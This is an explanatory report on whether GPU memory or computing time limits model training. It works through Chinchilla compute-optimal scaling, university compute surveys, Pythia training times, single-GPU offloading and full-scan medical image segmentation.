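A lab with spare memory could train a much larger model, but the larger model would usually be worse for the same computing. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights and fitted the curve

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the final loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that even a perfect model would have. A, B, α and β are fitted numbers. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text.

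Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a computing budget of C operations fixes the product of the two: C = 6ND. A larger model therefore has to train on fewer tokens. Replacing D with C/(6N) and setting the slope with respect to N to zero gives the best balance:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The fitted α and β are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which is the same for every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that α = 0.35 and B = 2.85A give the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight. The budget is then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the best size is

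N = √(C/120)

A hundred times the computing therefore calls for a model only ten times as large. A lab with a fixed deadline would need a hundred times as many GPUs, which would also provide a hundred times the memory, so it would have ten times as much memory per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule against Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They used the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, although its training state is a quarter the size. Meta later fitted its own curves to training runs of up to 10²² operations and extrapolated them to a run 3,800 times as large. The curves gave an optimal size of 402 billion weights, and Meta chose 405 billion.

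The table applies the 20-token rule to a 60-day run on three sets of GPUs. The H100 speeds come from Meta, and the other speeds are calculated from training times that Khandelwal and colleagues measured.

| GPUs | Operations in 60 days | Best model size | Training state | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 3090 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 billion weights | 16 GB | 24 GB |
| Eight A100s | 1.0 × 10²² | 9.2 billion weights | 110 GB | 640 GB |
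| 16,384 H100s | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 530 billion weights | 6.4 TB | 1,311 TB |

Under the rule of 20 tokens per weight, the best model to train from scratch in two months has a training state that just fits in memory, even for the owner of one consumer GPU. But that rule is not settled. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fitted over 280 models and found that the best dense model for 10²² operations has 18.8 billion weights, twice the size the rule gives, and is trained on fewer than five tokens per weight. By that fit, the RTX 3090 owner should train a model of about 2.5 billion weights, whose training state takes 30 GB and does not fit. The eight A100s would still have plenty of room.

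*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some developers train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per weight because small models are cheap to run. Meta's extrapolation gave a ratio of 41. For a given budget, a higher ratio makes the training state even smaller.

Mixture-of-experts models are the main exception to the rule that memory is plentiful. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that adding experts always lowered the loss for a given computing budget, provided the model's size and the number of tokens were adjusted to match. The best number of experts therefore depends on the memory available. For a budget of 10²³ operations, they recommend one expert (a dense model) if the finished model has to run in 24 GB, eight experts for 80 GB, and 32 or more for 640 GB. Their largest model had 5 billion weights, so their advice for big budgets is an extrapolation. Training needs several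 times as much memory per weight as running the model, so it could restrict the choice further. LightningLM's builders ran into this limit on eight GPUs, where they froze their experts and trained only adapters.

### A university group

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources 3 out of 5 or lower.

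Newer evidence is similar. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers accepted at leading conferences from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, and most projects used between one and eight. Papers about training models from scratch made up only 13 percent of the total and used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Accepted papers leave out projects that researchers abandoned for lack of GPUs, so the figures may understate how much a shortage holds researchers back.

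Shared national machines help some groups more than others. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the US, used about three quarters of the computing time on national resources between 2014 and 2023.

#### Training from scratch

All 20 Pythia setups that Khandelwal and colleagues got to run with memory-saving methods had at least two GPUs. The largest Pythia model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, did not fit on a single GPU of any of the four types they tried, even an H100. The 11 setups that worked without those methods also lacked speed-ups that involve no trade-off, such as faster attention code, so comparing speeds with and without the memory-saving methods overstates how much saving memory sped up training.

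The table gives the estimated days to train three Pythia models on eight GPUs, using the original schedule of about 300 billion tokens for each.

| Model size | Eight A100s (80 GB each) | Eight RTX 3090s (24 GB each) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 9 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 2.8 billion weights | 35 | 177 | 5.1 |
| 6.9 billion weights | 77 | 1,250 | 16 |

An A100 can do about 4.4 times as many operations per second as an RTX 3090. The gap in training time is smaller than that for the smallest of these models, but nearly four times bigger for the largest. The gap for the largest is probably that wide because the RTX 3090s have so little memory left for activations that the software has to use slower settings, and because they exchange data more slowly.

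It also reversed which machine was the better buy. At 2024 prices, a server with eight RTX 3090s cost about $21,000 and one with eight A100s about $163,000. Per training run, the 3090 server cost less than half as much as the A100 server for the 1-billion-weight model, but about twice as much for the 6.9-billion-weight one.

More memory would not have made it practical to train the largest model on the cheaper server. Even if the RTX 3090s had still taken only 3.3 times as long as the A100s, training would have taken about 250 days, and few university groups can keep eight GPUs for that long. Cutting the training text to 20 tokens per weight would more than halve the time, to about 35 days on the A100s and 575 on the RTX 3090s with their existing memory.

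Groups that accept a smaller model can finish training it. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) describes training a 1-billion-weight model in about 600 GPU-hours on GH200s, enough for roughly 80 billion tokens at the reported speed. Four GH200s would take about six days.

#### Adapting an existing model

Between 70 and 80 percent of the researchers in the 2024 survey used GPUs for work such as adapting models, running them and training small ones. Memory stops a university group from adapting a large model. Holding the 840 GB of training state for a 70-billion-weight model takes eleven A100s. But training the model on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single A100 could do in five hours at the speed it reached in the Pythia runs.

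A group with four A100s has 320 GB of memory, so it has to use offloading, adapters or a smaller model. Offloading suits this job because a run that takes several times as long still finishes within a day or two. Forty-one percent of respondents also said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, and one complained that this ruled out models with more than 7 billion weights.

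### One consumer GPU

The training state of a 14-billion-weight model takes up seven times the 24 GB of memory on an RTX 3090. Yuan and colleagues report that MegaTrain, which keeps that state in host memory, trained such a model on this GPU at 341 tokens per second. The older offloading system they compared it with ran out of memory even with one example per batch.

Training on a trillion tokens at 341 tokens per second would take 93 years. The table uses MegaTrain's measured speeds for three model sizes to compare a small adaptation job with training from scratch on 20 tokens per weight.

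| Model size | Tokens per second | 10 million tokens | 20 tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 1,792 | 1.5 hours | 1.1 years |
| 7 billion weights | 768 | 3.6 hours | 5.8 years |
| 14 billion weights | 341 | 8 hours | 26 years |

Time in the last column rises faster than model size because a larger model needs more tokens and takes longer to process each one. Training from scratch takes 4.5 times as long when the size doubles from 7 to 14 billion weights. A GPU with unlimited memory but the same speed would hardly change these times, so memory-efficient training does not make it possible for one person to build a competitive language model at home.

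Adaptation is different because it is quick enough for the owner to wait. Yuan and colleagues adapted their models on 276,500 mathematics problems. If each problem and its answer come to 300 tokens, one pass takes about 30 hours for the 7-billion-weight model and just under three days for the 14-billion-weight one. Without streaming, the larger model would not run, so this memory-saving method changed what the owner of one GPU could build.

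Computing time becomes the limit again as the collection of text grows. For a company adapting the 14-billion-weight model to its own documents, training would take three and a half days on 100 million tokens, about five weeks on a billion, and 340 days on 10 billion.

### A hospital imaging group

Medical datasets are small. In the benchmark by Isensee and colleagues, the original nnU-Net trains in 9 hours on one A100 and uses 7.7 GB of memory. By default, it trains on 500,000 crops, two per step, which is enough to cover every voxel in the liver scans nearly 90 times.

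A scan of 512 × 512 × 512 voxels holds 64 crops of 128 × 128 × 128, so one pass through it takes about 64 times the arithmetic and activation memory of a pass through one crop. A single crop takes up nearly 4 GB, so the full scan needs about 250 GB, which is more than three A100s can hold.

How long full-scan training takes depends on the schedule:

- Processing the same number of voxels as the default would take the same 9 hours, but the network would see only about 7,800 scans and get far fewer weight updates.
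- Keeping the default number of steps, with two full scans in each, would take 64 times as long, or 24 days.

Recomputing activations would stretch the longer run to about 32 days, which is slow but possible for a group that owns one A100. The slowest network in the benchmark already took almost ten days. Memory can therefore be the binding limit for such a group, because one GPU is fast enough to finish the training but has far too little memory to do it without recomputation. Isensee and colleagues also left the largest version of STU-Net out of the benchmark because it needed more memory than their 40 GB GPU had.

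A group in this position could then train on full scans, but accuracy may hardly improve, because quadrupling nnU-Net's memory raised its score by at most 2 points. The group would also have to repeat the run to check the result. Five runs, as in the benchmark, would take 120 days on one A100, or 24 days on five.

Memory is the limit only for a certain range of scan sizes. Smaller scans fit on the GPU, and for larger ones the limit is computing time. A scan twice as fine in each direction needs eight times the arithmetic, which turns the 24-day run into one of more than six months. For a group with an RTX 3090, computing time would become the limit at a smaller scan size. If the GPU were 3.3 times slower than an A100, as in the 1-billion-weight Pythia run, the full-scan schedule would take about 80 days before any recomputing.
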